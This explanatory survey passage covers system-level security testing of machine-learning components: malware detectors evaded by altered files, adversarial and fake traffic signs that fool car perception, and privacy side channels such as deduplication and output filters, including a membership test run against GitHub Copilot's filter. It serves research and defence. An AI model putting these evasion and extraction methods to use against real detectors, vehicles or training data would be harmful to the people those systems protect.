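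1. The signature level has 236 YARA rules and an allowlist of 2,648 Windows system files. The researchers discarded every rule that flagged a harmless file in the training data, so the rules no longer use up the allowance for false alarms.
2. The static level uses a large set of decision trees to estimate the probability *p* that a program is malicious.
3. The dynamic level runs the program in an emulator, and a neural network judges the resulting report.

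The simplest version of OBELISK has one threshold at the static level. It blocks programs that score above the threshold and sends the rest to the emulator. Harmless programs therefore always go through the slowest step, and the average decision takes at least four seconds.

The other versions save time by sending a program to the emulator only if *p* falls between two thresholds, δ and 1 − δ. The system clears the program if *p* is at or below δ and blocks it if *p* is at or above 1 − δ.

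Suppose a program scores 0.03. If δ is 0.037, the score is below the lower threshold, so the system clears the program without running it. If δ is 0.0032, the score falls between the thresholds of 0.0032 and 0.9968, so the program goes to the emulator. If the program is malware that its author altered to score 0.03, the alteration is enough to evade the whole detector at the larger δ. At the smaller δ, the author must either reduce the score to about a tenth of that or get past the dynamic level as well.

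### Thirty-seven versions of one detector

The researchers tried 12 values of δ, from 0.0001 to 0.037, in three families of systems. With the single-threshold version, this made 37 configurations. The families differ in how much data the developers use to train each model:

| Version | Thresholds at the static level | Training data for the static model | Training data for the dynamic model |
|---|---|---|---|
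| Standard | One | All 100,212 programs | All 67,611 emulator reports |
| OBV1 | Two | All 100,212 programs | All 67,611 emulator reports |
| OBV2 | Two | The 79,319 programs that signatures don't settle | All 67,611 emulator reports |
| OBV3 | Two | The same 79,319 programs | Only reports on programs the static model is unsure about |

OBV3 sensibly trains each model on the kind of program it will receive from the previous level. It also saves a lot of time. At the largest δ, the static model gives uncertain results for so few programs that only 3,373 reports remain for training the dynamic model.

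The test data contained 17,495 malicious programs and 19,809 harmless ones. With every configuration adjusted to raise false alarms on about 1% of harmless programs, OBV3 with the largest δ detected about 96% of the malware. It was also the fastest configuration to train and one of the fastest to use.

Detection of ordinary malware generally improved as δ increased. A larger δ leaves fewer decisions to the dynamic level, which is less accurate than the static level. A team that tested only ordinary files would therefore have good reason to choose a large δ, since it appears to make the detector faster and more accurate.

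### Four levels of attacker knowledge

Ponte and colleagues then selected 700 malicious programs, 100 from each of seven malware families, and altered them to avoid detection. They used two published methods, both of which add content that doesn't change what the program does. The attacks represent four levels of knowledge:

| What the attacker knows | What the attacker uses to prepare the files |
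|---|---|
| Nothing about the detector's parts | A public substitute for the static model |
| The signatures | The real signatures and the substitute model |
| The static model | The real static model |
| The signatures and the static model | Both real components |

The attacker never knows the value of δ and never attacks the dynamic level directly. These limits are plausible for some products, because antivirus companies often install signatures and static models on customers' computers, where an attacker can study them, but run dynamic analysis in the cloud. The researchers counted an attack on a program as successful if at least one altered version got through the whole detector.

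### Which levels stopped the attacks

In the standard version, signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know them and about 25% when the attacker did. They correctly settled about 13% of the ordinary test files. A test on ordinary files would therefore have greatly understated the importance of signatures against an attacker who didn't know them.

Part of this protection is accidental. One of the attack methods copies pieces of harmless programs into malware to make it look less suspicious, and the copied pieces sometimes match a signature. In their 2025 study, Ponte and colleagues traced many blocked attacks to a single rule, which included a condition meant to keep it from flagging a certain harmless program. When the attack copied only fragments of that program, the condition no longer applied and the rule flagged the malware. An attacker who has the rules can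 check for such matches in advance and use different pieces.

The standard version was the most robust against almost every attacker, and OBV3 was the least robust family. Within OBV3, a δ of 0.0032 worked best, lowering detection by an average of less than 10% compared with the standard version.

OBV3 detected 96% of ordinary malware, but using the largest δ caused two problems. The range of scores that the system clears immediately was wide enough for attackers to defeat the whole detector by fooling the static model alone. Altered programs that passed the first two levels reached a dynamic model trained on only 3,373 reports, and that model stopped almost none of them.

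The attacks also slowed the detector. Altered files are larger, so they take longer to process, and those that pass the first two levels trigger emulation. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether an attacker could deliberately overload the emulator this way, which would resemble the flood attack on the bank.

The researchers recommend the standard version for companies that can wait several seconds for each decision. They suggest OBV3 with a δ of 0.0032 if no single constraint dominates. The ordinary test could not have led a company to this choice, because it measures what a larger δ saves but not how much it helps an attacker.

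### How component tests err in both directions

Testing a component alone can make a system seem less secure than it is. The clearest measurement comes from OBELISK's forerunner. Ponte, Trizna and colleagues (2024), in *SLIFER*, took 388 malicious programs that they had altered to fool the detector's strongest static model. By design, that model caught none of them. The complete detector caught most:

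| What examined the 388 programs | Share caught |
|---|---|
| The targeted static model alone | 0% |
| The complete detector | 86% |
| The detector without dynamic analysis | 76% |
| The detector without signatures | 71% |

Removing signatures reduced detection by 15 percentage points and removing dynamic analysis reduced it by 10, so signatures caught more programs that the other layers missed. These two figures account for only 25 of the 86 points. The other 61 must come from programs that the detector's second static model caught, or that signatures and dynamic analysis both caught, so the layers overlap. The three email controls could overlap in the same way.

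A component test can also make a system seem more secure than it is. Magika scored 99% on ordinary files, but a sender could change that result with a few bytes. Tests of Gmail's specialised scanners could also be misleading, because a PDF scanner might detect every malicious PDF in its own test but can't help if the router sends the PDF somewhere else.

An attack on one component can weaken another. Some signatures apply only to files below a certain size, to reduce false alarms. In the SLIFER experiment, the content that researchers added to malware to fool the static model pushed some files over these limits, so signatures that had matched the originals no longer did. Testing the signatures only on the original files would not have revealed this.

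Gmail illustrates each kind of error. The accuracy test overstated how reliably Magika would route a malicious file. Treating the later attack on Magika as a result for Gmail would overstate the danger, because the file-extension rules would still send many of the misidentified files to the right scanner.

A test makes the system look weaker than it is if it leaves out other defences, and stronger if it leaves out an attacker who adapts to the defences. The second error arises because, as Ponte and colleagues argue, such an attacker can concentrate on the files that get past every level. A test of one component often leaves out both, so its result alone doesn't show which error is larger.

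### What testing the whole system costs

OBELISK's emulator takes about 8.1 seconds per program, while extracting features for the static model takes about 0.26 seconds. This difference greatly affects which attacks researchers can practically run.

The most direct way to attack the complete detector would be to alter a program repeatedly, submitting each version and using the result to choose the next alteration. The attack methods in the OBELISK study allowed up to 500 attempts per program. If every attempt reached the emulator, 500 attempts would take 67.5 minutes on one emulator, attacking all 700 programs would take about 33 days, and repeating this for all 37 configurations would take more than three years. The actual time would be shorter because signatures and the static model would classify some attempts before they reached the emulator, and several machines could share the work.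 By comparison, extracting static features for 500 attempts on each of the 700 programs would take only about 25 hours.

As a compromise, Ponte and colleagues prepared the attacks against the signatures and the static model, then ran the finished files through the complete detector. Each file therefore needs at most one emulator run per configuration. Emulating a set of 700 files would take about an hour and a half, so comparing many configurations is practical.

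Emulation also makes training slow. Producing all 67,611 reports one after another would take about 152 hours, compared with less than eight hours for the 3,373 reports that OBV3 uses at the largest δ. Using fewer reports saves time but leaves OBV3's dynamic level with little training data.

For Gmail, the main obstacle was access. Anybody could download Magika and attack it on a thousand files, but sending live malware through a public email service required its operators' cooperation. The researchers demonstrated the result with only one file.

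### Why OBELISK's robustness figures are optimistic

The compromise may underestimate attackers, because one who received answers from the complete detector would do at least as well as the simulated ones. The study also includes no attacks designed to fool the dynamic level because, according to Ponte and colleagues, the existing tools are unpublished, outdated or unable to produce working programs. Real attackers may have better tools, so the measured robustness is an upper limit. Ponte and colleagues still consider their comparison between configurations sound. That seems likely for the differences caused by δ, but a strong attack on the dynamic level could reduce the standard version's lead, since that version relies on emulation the most.

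The data also limited the findings. The malware dates from January and April 2022, and the researchers didn't study how detection changes over a longer period. The data included packed files, but the researchers didn't separately measure packing and obfuscation, which malware authors commonly use to disguise programs.

Finally, the researchers excluded programs that the detector couldn't process, but a commercial product needs a rule for them. In the SLIFER experiment, 7% of the altered programs made the analysis fail, and the detector treated them as harmless. Treating them as malicious would have raised detection from 86% to 93%, but the same rule would have caused false alarms on at least a quarter of harmless files. Like the bank's fallback, treating failures as harmless spares ordinary users trouble, but it lets an attacker get a file through by making the analysis crash.

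## Traffic signs and driving systems: model errors that the vehicle may absorb

Driving is a good place to look for cases where a component fails its test but the system still behaves correctly. A car approaching a stop sign photographs it many times a second, so it may stop in time even if its software misses the sign in half of those pictures. Gmail's router, by contrast, classifies each attachment only once, so a single mistake could keep a malicious PDF from reaching the right scanner.

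### From the camera to the brakes

A driving system handles a stop sign in stages. The camera takes perhaps 20 pictures a second. The detector, a neural network, marks and labels the signs in each picture. The tracker links detections across pictures, so that a single missed or false detection doesn't erase or create a sign. The planner decides where the car has to stop, and the controller works the brakes.

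A tracker typically has two settings, *H* and *R*. It starts tracking a sign once the detector has found it in *H* pictures in a row, and drops the sign after *R* misses in a row. *R* is 5 in Autoware, an open-source driving system, and 40 in one research tracker.

Researchers had shown many times that stickers or printed patterns can hide a stop sign from a detector. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, asked whether such attacks also make a car drive through the sign. That depends on how far the car is from the sign when the detector fails.

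### Which missed detections matter

A car travelling at speed *v* that slows at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of

d = v² / 2a

to stop. At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, hard braking at 6 m/s² takes 15 metres and gentle braking at 3.4 m/s² takes 26.

Suppose the detector can normally find the sign from 45 metres away, and the sign stands at the stop line. The car moves 0.67 metres between pictures. The tracker needs four detections in a row, during which the car travels about 2.7 metres. The planner starts braking at the last point from which the car can still stop, and it always finishes a stop it has begun.

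| Where the detector misses the sign | Hard braking, *R* = 5 | Hard braking, *R* = 40 | Gentle braking, *R* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 45 to 25 metres | Stops | Stops | Crosses the line at 12 mph |
| From 35 to 12 metres | Crosses the line at 18 mph | Stops | Crosses the line at 24 mph |
| From 12 metres onwards | Stops | Stops | Stops |

In the second row, the tracker has the sign at 35 metres but drops it after five misses, so the planner does not brake at 15 metres. The detector finds the sign again at 12 metres and the tracker picks it up at about 9, which is too late. With *R* = 40, the tracker keeps the sign throughout the gap.

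The failure in the first row covers 44% of the approach and the one in the second row 51%. A test that counted only missed pictures would score them almost equally, although the first is harmless to a car that brakes hard and the second may cause a crash. The planner's guarantee depends on the interface assumption that the tracker is tracking the sign by the time braking must begin, and an average over the whole approach reveals little about whether that assumption holds.

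### Five attacks and no missed stops

Wang, Luo and their co-authors tested five pairings of a published attack with a detector. They put printed signs at the roadside and filmed them from the driving lane, from 45 metres away down to 4. They measured how often each detector found the sign in each stretch of road, then fed those rates into a driving simulator. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of the pictures from one stretch, the simulator dropped 60% of the detections there at random. The simulated car had a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, two driving systems in real use.

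The attacks hid the sign at rates from 5% to 71%, with an average of about 45%. None made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, in ten runs at each speed. They worked best at long range, where missing the sign does little harm. One attack on the YOLO v3 detector hid the sign in about half of all pictures, but the detector still found it in 90% of those taken from 15 to 20 metres away. At 30 mph, the car reaches that range just before it has to brake.

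The zero result depended on the car's settings. In another test at 35 mph, Wang and colleagues combined three trackers with two braking rates. One of the original attacks never caused a violation when the car could brake at 6 m/s², but with gentler braking it succeeded in up to half of the runs. The average success rate over all six combinations was 18%.

Dropping detections at random may also have favoured the car. If the detector misses 60% of frames independently, the chance that it misses any particular five in a row is about 8%. Clustered misses would make the tracker lose the sign more often. There is some evidence that misses are scattered, since Evtimov and colleagues saw a model's predictions on physical attacks vary a lot from one video frame to the next. They suggest treating this variation as a possible indication of an attack.

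### An attack designed around the car

The researchers then looked for what the earlier attacks had left out. An attacker usually optimises a pattern on many simulated views of the sign, so that it works at different distances. Earlier designers had chosen the sign's size in these views evenly from a range, which doesn't match what a camera records. If a sign has real width *L* and the camera has focal length *f*, the sign's width in the picture at distance *D* is

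s = L × f / D.

A car approaching a sign at constant speed takes as long to go from 40 metres away to 30 as from 15 to 5, but the sign's image grows by a third over the first stretch and triples over the second. Choosing sizes evenly therefore gives too much weight to close-up views. In a real approach, the number of pictures at size *s* is proportional to 1/*s*², and the new design chose sizes in that proportion.

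The second omission was that earlier designers picked the range of distances without considering where the car must brake. The new design concentrated on a critical range, from the distance at which the detector starts to find the sign down to the minimum braking distance.

| Detector | Sign hidden in the critical range, original attack | Sign hidden in the critical range, new design | Stop-sign violations with the new design |
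|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 33% | 85% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3 | 34% | 66% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLO v5 | 27% | 57% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The average violation rate in these six settings rose from 0% to about 72%. Correcting the sizes alone raised it to only 20%, and correcting the range alone to 28%. Each figure in the table comes from ten runs, so the 10% is a single violation, and even that required an extra change to the pattern. The table leaves out speeds at which the car also ran unaltered signs. YOLO v2 found an unaltered sign in less than a third of pictures at 15 to 20 metres, which is too late for a car at 35 mph even without an attack.

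The attack's score over the whole approach rose much less, from 41% to 62% for YOLO v5. Comparing the two designs on the detector alone would have shown a moderate improvement but missed the change from no violations to many.

The car absorbed fewer errors when the object was a pedestrian. An existing T-shirt pattern designed to hide its wearer from a detector led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and the new design raised this to 82%. A result for stop signs therefore doesn't show how even the same car would respond to other objects.

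### Commercial cars that store signs

These attackers had full knowledge of the detector, and the car was simulated. A thief or vandal attacking a car on sale today has to prepare the attack on a public model and hope that it transfers to the car's own model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs (2019)* reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving.

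In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They prepared each attack on two public detectors. They then drove each car past printed stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park, and checked whether the car displayed the sign to the driver when it should. Not every car recognised both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign.

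Only two of the 30 worked, a success rate of 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transferring attacks between research models. Both worked against the same car's stop-sign recognition, in all three attempts each. The published attacks therefore don't threaten cars in general, but two of them reliably defeated a product from a leading brand.

The researchers suspected that the cars store signs. To test this, they showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. A tracker typically keeps a lost object for three seconds at most, whereas these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position.

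This memory has opposite effects on two kinds of attack. An attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed for the whole approach, because one successful detection is enough for the car to store it. An attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once. Divide the approach into *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and let *fⱼ* be the attack's success rate in stretch *j*. Then

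P(hide) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

P(fake) = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ).

With five stretches and a success rate of 50% in each, the hiding attack works 3% of the time and the fake sign works 97% of the time, though both would get the same score in a test of the detector. When the researchers applied the first formula to three hiding attacks made with full knowledge of the detector, the scores fell from 57%, 87% and 48% to 7%, 45% and 5%.

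The formulas treat the stretches as independent. Like the three email controls, the stretches could be far from independent, because a pattern that fools the detector at 20 metres may well fool it at 15. If the failures overlapped completely, each attack in the example would succeed half the time.

The memory also doesn't fully explain the road results. The car that was fooled by two attacks stored signs, while the only car that didn't store them resisted all six attacks on it. Other differences between the cars must matter too, but outsiders can't inspect the software to find them. Wang and colleagues say only that the memory might be a major factor.

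The tests ran at 5 mph for safety, which probably made hiding a sign harder than it would be in traffic. A car takes about 18 seconds to cover 40 metres at that speed and 3 seconds at 30 mph, so the attack had to keep working for six times as long. The estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 is generous, because it counts all the sales of five brands, although the researchers drove one model from each of four.

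### Signs that only the car detects

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the easier kind of attack in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used an image generator to make patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but that a detector classifies as traffic signs. An attacker could put one on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching a real sign. A false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could make a car brake suddenly and cause a rear-end collision.

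The patterns worked in 83% of physical tests across different distances, angles, lighting and types of sign. They worked 97% of the time on the sign-recognition systems of two leading car brands. In a separate test on PASS, a platform for evaluating complete driving systems, they caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, whereas earlier attacks never did. The tests on the car brands' systems measured recognition, and braking was tested only on PASS, so the results make a dangerous stop in a production car plausible but don't demonstrate one.

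This result fits the prediction that storing signs makes them easier to fake. But the new patterns are also better than the old ones, and the study doesn't separate the two causes. Two of its researchers also worked on both earlier studies, so it isn't a fully independent check.

### Searching only where an error could matter

These studies began with a known attack and examined how the vehicle would respond. Assessors can also begin with the vehicle and work out which perception errors to look for. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) does this for an emergency braking system, using falsification, a search for a case in which a system breaks a stated requirement.

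Their simulated car uses radar for obstacles within 30 metres and a camera with an image classifier for anything farther away. It starts at up to 40 mph and up to 60 metres from a stationary car. The requirement is that the two never collide. Trying every speed and distance with every possible camera image is out of the question, so the method splits the search:

1. Simulate the car with a perfect classifier, and record the starting speeds and distances from which it avoids a collision. Call this set *U*⁺.
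2. Simulate it again with a classifier that is always wrong. Call the safe set *U*⁻.
3. Keep the situations that are in *U*⁺ but not in *U*⁻. This is the region of uncertainty, where the classifier's answer could decide whether the car crashes.
4. Generate camera images that match those situations, and search for ones that the real classifier gets wrong.
5. Put each error back into the full simulation and check whether the car collides. If it doesn't, update the region and continue until a collision turns up or time runs out.

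The first two steps need no images, because the simulation assumes the classifier's answer. They also identify situations that need no further work on the classifier. If the car crashes even with a perfect classifier, the fault is elsewhere. A classifier error is probably harmless in situations where the car stays safe even when the classifier is always wrong.

For the fourth step, the researchers varied the brightness of a picture of a desert road and the other car's sideways position and distance, rather than searching through individual pixels. The errors of AlexNet, a well-known classifier, clustered where the car was in the middle of the road, perhaps because it was trained on few such pictures. Another classifier, Inception-v3, made an isolated error when the car was less than 5 metres away. This didn't affect safety because the braking system relies on radar at that distance.

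Even inside the region of uncertainty, only some errors caused a collision. The score in this table is positive if the car stays clear and negative if it crashes:

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Score after a classifier error |
|---|---|---|
| 24 mph | 35 metres | 7.4 |
| 25 mph | 45 metres | 7.7 |
| 28 mph | 50 metres | 9.9 |
| 25 mph | 40 metres | −24.6 |
| 27 mph | 45 metres | −23.9 |
| 31 mph | 56 metres | −24.4 |

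The car stopped safely from 24 mph at 35 metres but crashed from 25 mph at 40 metres. A simple rule about speed and distance wouldn't have predicted both results, which is why the last step runs the whole simulation again. In the 27 mph case, Dreossi and colleagues also moved the obstacle sideways so that the classifier recognised it. The car then stopped in time, which confirms that the classifier's error caused the crash.

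In their second example, a simulated car relied on its camera to detect cows on the road. Unlike the first car, it had no radar to fall back on at close range. The classifier was right on 95% of its validation images, but most of the errors the researchers found and tested led to a collision.

The bank could use the same method on its fraud service. During the flood attack, thefts would get through even with a perfect model, so searching for more ways to fool the model would waste time. If another program already refuses every card reported stolen, the model's errors on those cards don't matter either. The testers could then concentrate on thefts from cards that nobody has reported yet.

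The method can find faults but can't prove that a car is safe, and it finds only faults that break the chosen requirement. A car that stops for a fake sign hasn't hit anything in front of it, so assessors who worry about rear-end collisions need a second requirement about unnecessary braking. A classifier that alternately detects and misses an obstacle may be worse than one that is always wrong, because it could make the car brake and accelerate repeatedly. Neither of the first two simulations would show this.

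### Whether absorbed errors give false comfort

An attacker can use this kind of analysis as well as a tester can, because the critical range and the region of uncertainty show where fooling the model is worth the effort. The 2023 study is the clearest evidence for the objection, because the same team that measured no violations caused them in most runs after designing an attack around the car. The earlier result showed that the car could absorb five existing attacks, none of which was designed to account for its braking.

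The objection is weaker for attackers who know little about the car. The redesign required full access to the detector, and most hiding attacks prepared without it failed on commercial cars. But the fake signs of 2025 transferred to commercial systems, so keeping the software secret is a weak defence against fake signs.

The four studies support different kinds of claim:

| Study | What the researchers tested | Question it can answer |
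|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Printed signs and real detectors, with a simulated car | Does a given attack make this driving system run a stop sign, and which settings matter? |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Four production cars at 5 mph | Do published hiding attacks keep these cars from displaying a sign? |
| Ma and colleagues | Two commercial recognition systems, and braking on a test platform | Can a pattern that people overlook register as a sign? |
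| Dreossi and colleagues | Real classifiers with generated images and simulated cars | In which situations should testers look for classifier errors? |

None of them gives the probability that an attack on a public road would cause a crash. That probability would also depend on how often anyone tries and whether the driver notices.

Simulation adds its own errors. The National Academies warn that models trained on simulated data can do worse on real data, and the same mismatch can mislead testers. An image search that varies only position and brightness on a desert road can't find an error that occurs in rain. Simulated brakes may also work better than worn ones on a wet surface, and weaker braking widens the range in which a missed sign matters. Assessors can reduce this problem by repeating the most dangerous simulated cases on a test track and by rerunning the analysis whenever engineers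 change the tracker or the braking limits, even if the detector stays the same.

Because perception will never be perfect, the National Academies want designers to allow for its errors, for example by having a car slow down when it can't identify an object ahead. At 20 mph, hard braking takes less than 7 metres instead of 15, so the detector has more time to find a sign before the car must brake. The drawback resembles that of refusing every payment without a score, because anyone who could prevent the car from identifying objects could also keep it slow.

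## Private training and data deduplication: protections that weaken each other

The components in the malware and driving cases were evaluated with tests, which cover only the inputs tried. Some training algorithms have a mathematical proof that they protect the privacy of the people in the training data, whatever that data contains. But the proof covers only the training algorithm, and an ordinary clean-up step before training can break the assumption the proof depends on.

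### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy counters membership inference by limiting how much any one record can affect the outcome of a computation. Let *A* be a training algorithm that involves some randomness, and let *S* and *S′* be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. The algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outcomes *O*,

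P(*A*(*S*) is in *O*) ≤ e^ε × P(*A*(*S′*) is in *O*).

The outcome here is the finished model, so the limit also applies to anything an outsider could learn by querying it. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

Suppose the bank trains a language model on letters from customers disputing a charge, and an outsider wants to know whether one customer's letter was among them. The outsider's method wrongly returns "yes" 1% of the time when the letter wasn't there. If ε is 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so the method can return "yes" at most 1.65% of the time when the letter was there, which makes it almost useless.

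This is the pure form of the definition. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) also gives a looser form, common in machine learning, that adds a small number δ to the right-hand side.

Engineers often train private models with an algorithm called DP-SGD. At each training step, it caps the influence of every record and adds enough random noise to hide the remaining influence. Its privacy proof relies on the interface assumption that adding one record to the data the bank collects changes the data that reaches the algorithm by one record.

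### How deduplication breaks the assumption

Deduplication removes identical or nearly identical records before training. Developers do it because models are much more likely to memorise text that appears repeatedly in the training data. Some developers delete every copy of a duplicated record, and others keep one.

Deduplication also seems to help differential privacy. If one customer's letter appears eight times in the training data, removing that customer changes eight records, so the guarantee for one record no longer describes the customer's protection.

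But with deduplication, whether one record is kept depends on the others. Suppose eight letters each closely resemble a ninth, but do not resemble one another closely enough to count as duplicates. Without the ninth letter, all eight stay. If the bank adds it, each of the eight has a duplicate, and a program that deletes all duplicates removes all nine, so one customer's letter changes the training data by eight records.

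To see what this does to the guarantee, imagine removing the eight letters one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. After *k* removals the limit is

e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(*k*ε).

With ε at 0.5 and *k* at 8, the factor rises from e^0.5, or about 1.6, to e^4, or about 55. The outsider who wrongly answers "yes" 1% of the time could now correctly answer "yes" up to 55% of the time when a letter was there. In the looser form, δ also grows, by a factor of about 83 with these values.

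The larger factor is an upper bound on the leak, so the actual leak may be much smaller, but the bank can no longer guarantee 1.6. This is an emergent risk because the training algorithm and the deduplication program each work as intended.

### Attacks through the parts around a model

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, showed that attackers can exploit this dependence. They use "privacy side channel" for a part of the system that lets an attacker learn much more than the model alone would reveal. They examined four kinds of component:

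| Component | Example | What the attacker learns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data filter | Deduplication | Whether an image was in the collected data | Found 98% of the images that were, with false alarms on 0.01% of those that weren't |
| Input preprocessor | Tokeniser, which splits text into the units a language model reads | The list of units, which can include rare names from the training text | Recovered GPT-2's whole list with about 820 million queries |
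| Output filter | A block on repeating training text | Text on the filter's list | Recovered about 90% of 1,000 secret keys, with an average of about 340,000 queries |
| Query filter | A detector that rejects images similar to earlier ones | Whether another user has sent a certain image | Right about all 2,000 images tested |

For the deduplication attack, the researchers trained image classifiers on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. The attacker adds a copy of the target picture with a wrong label, such as a cat labelled as a truck. If the target isn't in the collected data, the copy survives and the model learns the wrong label, but if the target is there, deduplication deletes both. The attacker then queries the model with the picture, and if it hasn't learned the wrong label, the target was probably in the data.

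Without deduplication, the best earlier attack found only 6.3% of the targets at the same false-alarm rate. When the program kept one picture from each identical set, the new attack found 41%, because the attacker's copy sometimes survived instead of the target.

Near-duplicates allow a stronger attack on deduplication programs that keep one copy. The researchers' program scored pairs of pictures for similarity, with 1 meaning identical, and treated pairs scoring 0.9 or more as duplicates. The researchers made eight pictures that each scored 0.9 against the target but only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 against one another. The program keeps all eight unless the target is also in the data, in which case it keeps only one of the nine pictures. This attack found 90% of the targets.

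The attacker must be able to add mislabelled records and query the finished model. Knowing how the program identifies duplicates helps, but a single exact copy also works against most of the methods the researchers tested. A gang could try something similar by sending letters to the bank, although it would have less control over the labels.

### Breaking the proven bound

Debenedetti and colleagues then put deduplication in front of DP-SGD. They added 256 near-duplicates of one picture to CIFAR-10, and trained 128 models on versions of the data with and without the original. After deduplication, the two versions differed by 256 pictures. The researchers used the success of a membership inference attack to estimate a lower limit on the real ε:

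| ε according to the analysis of DP-SGD | ε of the whole system, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 22 |

In the first row, multiplying by 256 would allow an ε of 256, so the measured leak was far above the guaranteed limit but far below that worst case.

The exact figures need some caution because an ε of 22 corresponds to a factor of about 3.6 billion, which is too large to confirm by counting results from 128 models. The estimates presumably depend on assumptions about how the attack's scores are distributed. The original guarantee fails whether or not those assumptions hold, because 256 records change.

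### Filters that reveal what they protect

An output filter that blocks training text can reveal more about the training data than the model does. Any passage the system produces can't be on the filter's list. To test whether a passage is on the list, an attacker repeats it many times in the prompt, so that any capable model would continue it. If the system doesn't, the filter probably blocked the passage because it is in the training data.

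In the secret-key experiment, the researchers put 1,000 keys on the filter's list but never trained the model on them. The attack still recovered most of the keys, one piece at a time. Private training would have made no difference because the keys leaked through the filter.

The researchers also tried the method on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. They took changes to a popular open-source project and checked which ones Copilot would reproduce with its filter on. It could reproduce every sampled change made after October 2021, so its developers had probably last collected training data in that month. The code was already public, so the test harmed nobody, but it shows that the attack can work without inside knowledge of the filter.

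The query filter exposes people who use the model rather than people in its training data. It looks for attackers who send many similar images while searching for one that fools the model. Because an attacker can open several accounts, the filter compares images from all users. Anyone can therefore upload a picture and learn from a rejection that somebody else has probably sent it before. A filter that checked each account separately wouldn't leak this, but an attacker could get past it by switching accounts.

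Defences against poisoning can leak information in the same way. In federated learning, several participants train a shared model without handing over their data. One defence, FoolsGold, reduces the influence of participants whose contributions look too similar, because one attacker may control them all. An attacker who holds other photographs of a particular person can join and see whether the defence reduces the attacker's own influence. In a test, this attack was 85% accurate at detecting whether that person was taking part, compared with 67.5% for a well-informed attacker who didn't exploit the defence. The test had only five ordinary participants and ten runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

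### Remedies, and what followed

Debenedetti and colleagues (2023) offer few remedies. They still recommend deduplication because they consider the privacy risks of repeated data far worse. Varying the similarity threshold at random wouldn't help much, since most of the attacker's images survive even if their guess at the threshold is off by 2%. Training on a random sample of the data would stop some attacks that use a single copy, but not those that use many. For the query filter, they suggest rejecting an image only after a random number of similar ones, but they leave this for others to test. They say the analysis must cover deduplication as well as training to restore the mathematical guarantee.

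In 2024, Hu and colleagues took up that analysis and calculated how much of a privacy guarantee survives when a step without privacy protection prepares the data. The loss depends on how many other records one person's record can affect, called *p* here, and on how far it can move each of them. Deleting a record counts as moving it by a distance of 1.

This makes it cheaper, in privacy terms, to merge near-duplicates than to delete them. Merging replaces each record in a group with the group's average, so no record moves farther than η, the distance within which records count as near-duplicates. For Laplace noise, a common way of making a calculated result private, and with records scaled to a standard size, the simplified limits are

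deleting: ε × (1 + *p*)

merging: ε × (1 + η*p*).

If ε is 0.5, *p* is 8 and η is 0.01, deleting raises the overall ε to 4.5, while merging raises it only to 0.54. The result for deleting is no better than counting nine changed records, the person's own and the eight others. However, merging leaves all the copies in the data, so it does not reduce memorisation.

Other preparation steps may do little harm. If 500 of 10,000 values are missing and the bank fills them in with the average of the others, ε rises from 0.5 to about 0.55 by the same kind of calculation.

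These limits apply only to well-behaved datasets. Hu and colleagues note that if every record resembles one central record but no other, adding that record can cause deduplication to delete the whole dataset. They say such data are usually of no practical interest, which is reasonable if nobody has tampered with the data, but the attacker in the 2023 study created this pattern on purpose.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) argue in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that developers should evaluate privacy across the whole application. A defence against memorisation, for instance, won't help if the application retrieves documents that the user has no right to see.

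### Landseer: testing defences together

Deduplication and private training are only one pair of defences. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) built software that automatically tests many combinations. They surveyed 35 published defences and got 11 of them working in one pipeline, which gave more than 700 combinations. Another 11 had no public code.

Each defence acts before, during or after training, or when the model is in use. For each combination of defences, Landseer measures the model's accuracy and how well each defence still works. It then compares these results with those for the same combination without one of the defences. A change of less than 2% counts as noise, and a change of more than 5% as severe.

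The study compares 15 pairs with earlier research. Eight conflicted, meaning that at least one measure got worse, and seven did not. The table lists each pair once:

| Defence | Conflicted with | No conflict with |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training against evasion | Watermarking, backdoor removal, fingerprinting, explanations, differential privacy applied in use | None |
| Differentially private training | Protection against evasion added after training, fingerprinting | Outlier removal before training, backdoor removal, explanations |
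| Watermarking, a hidden response that proves who owns a model | Backdoor removal | Explanations |
| Backdoor removal after training | None further | Fingerprinting, explanations |
| Fingerprinting, which identifies a stolen model from its ordinary behaviour | None further | Explanations |

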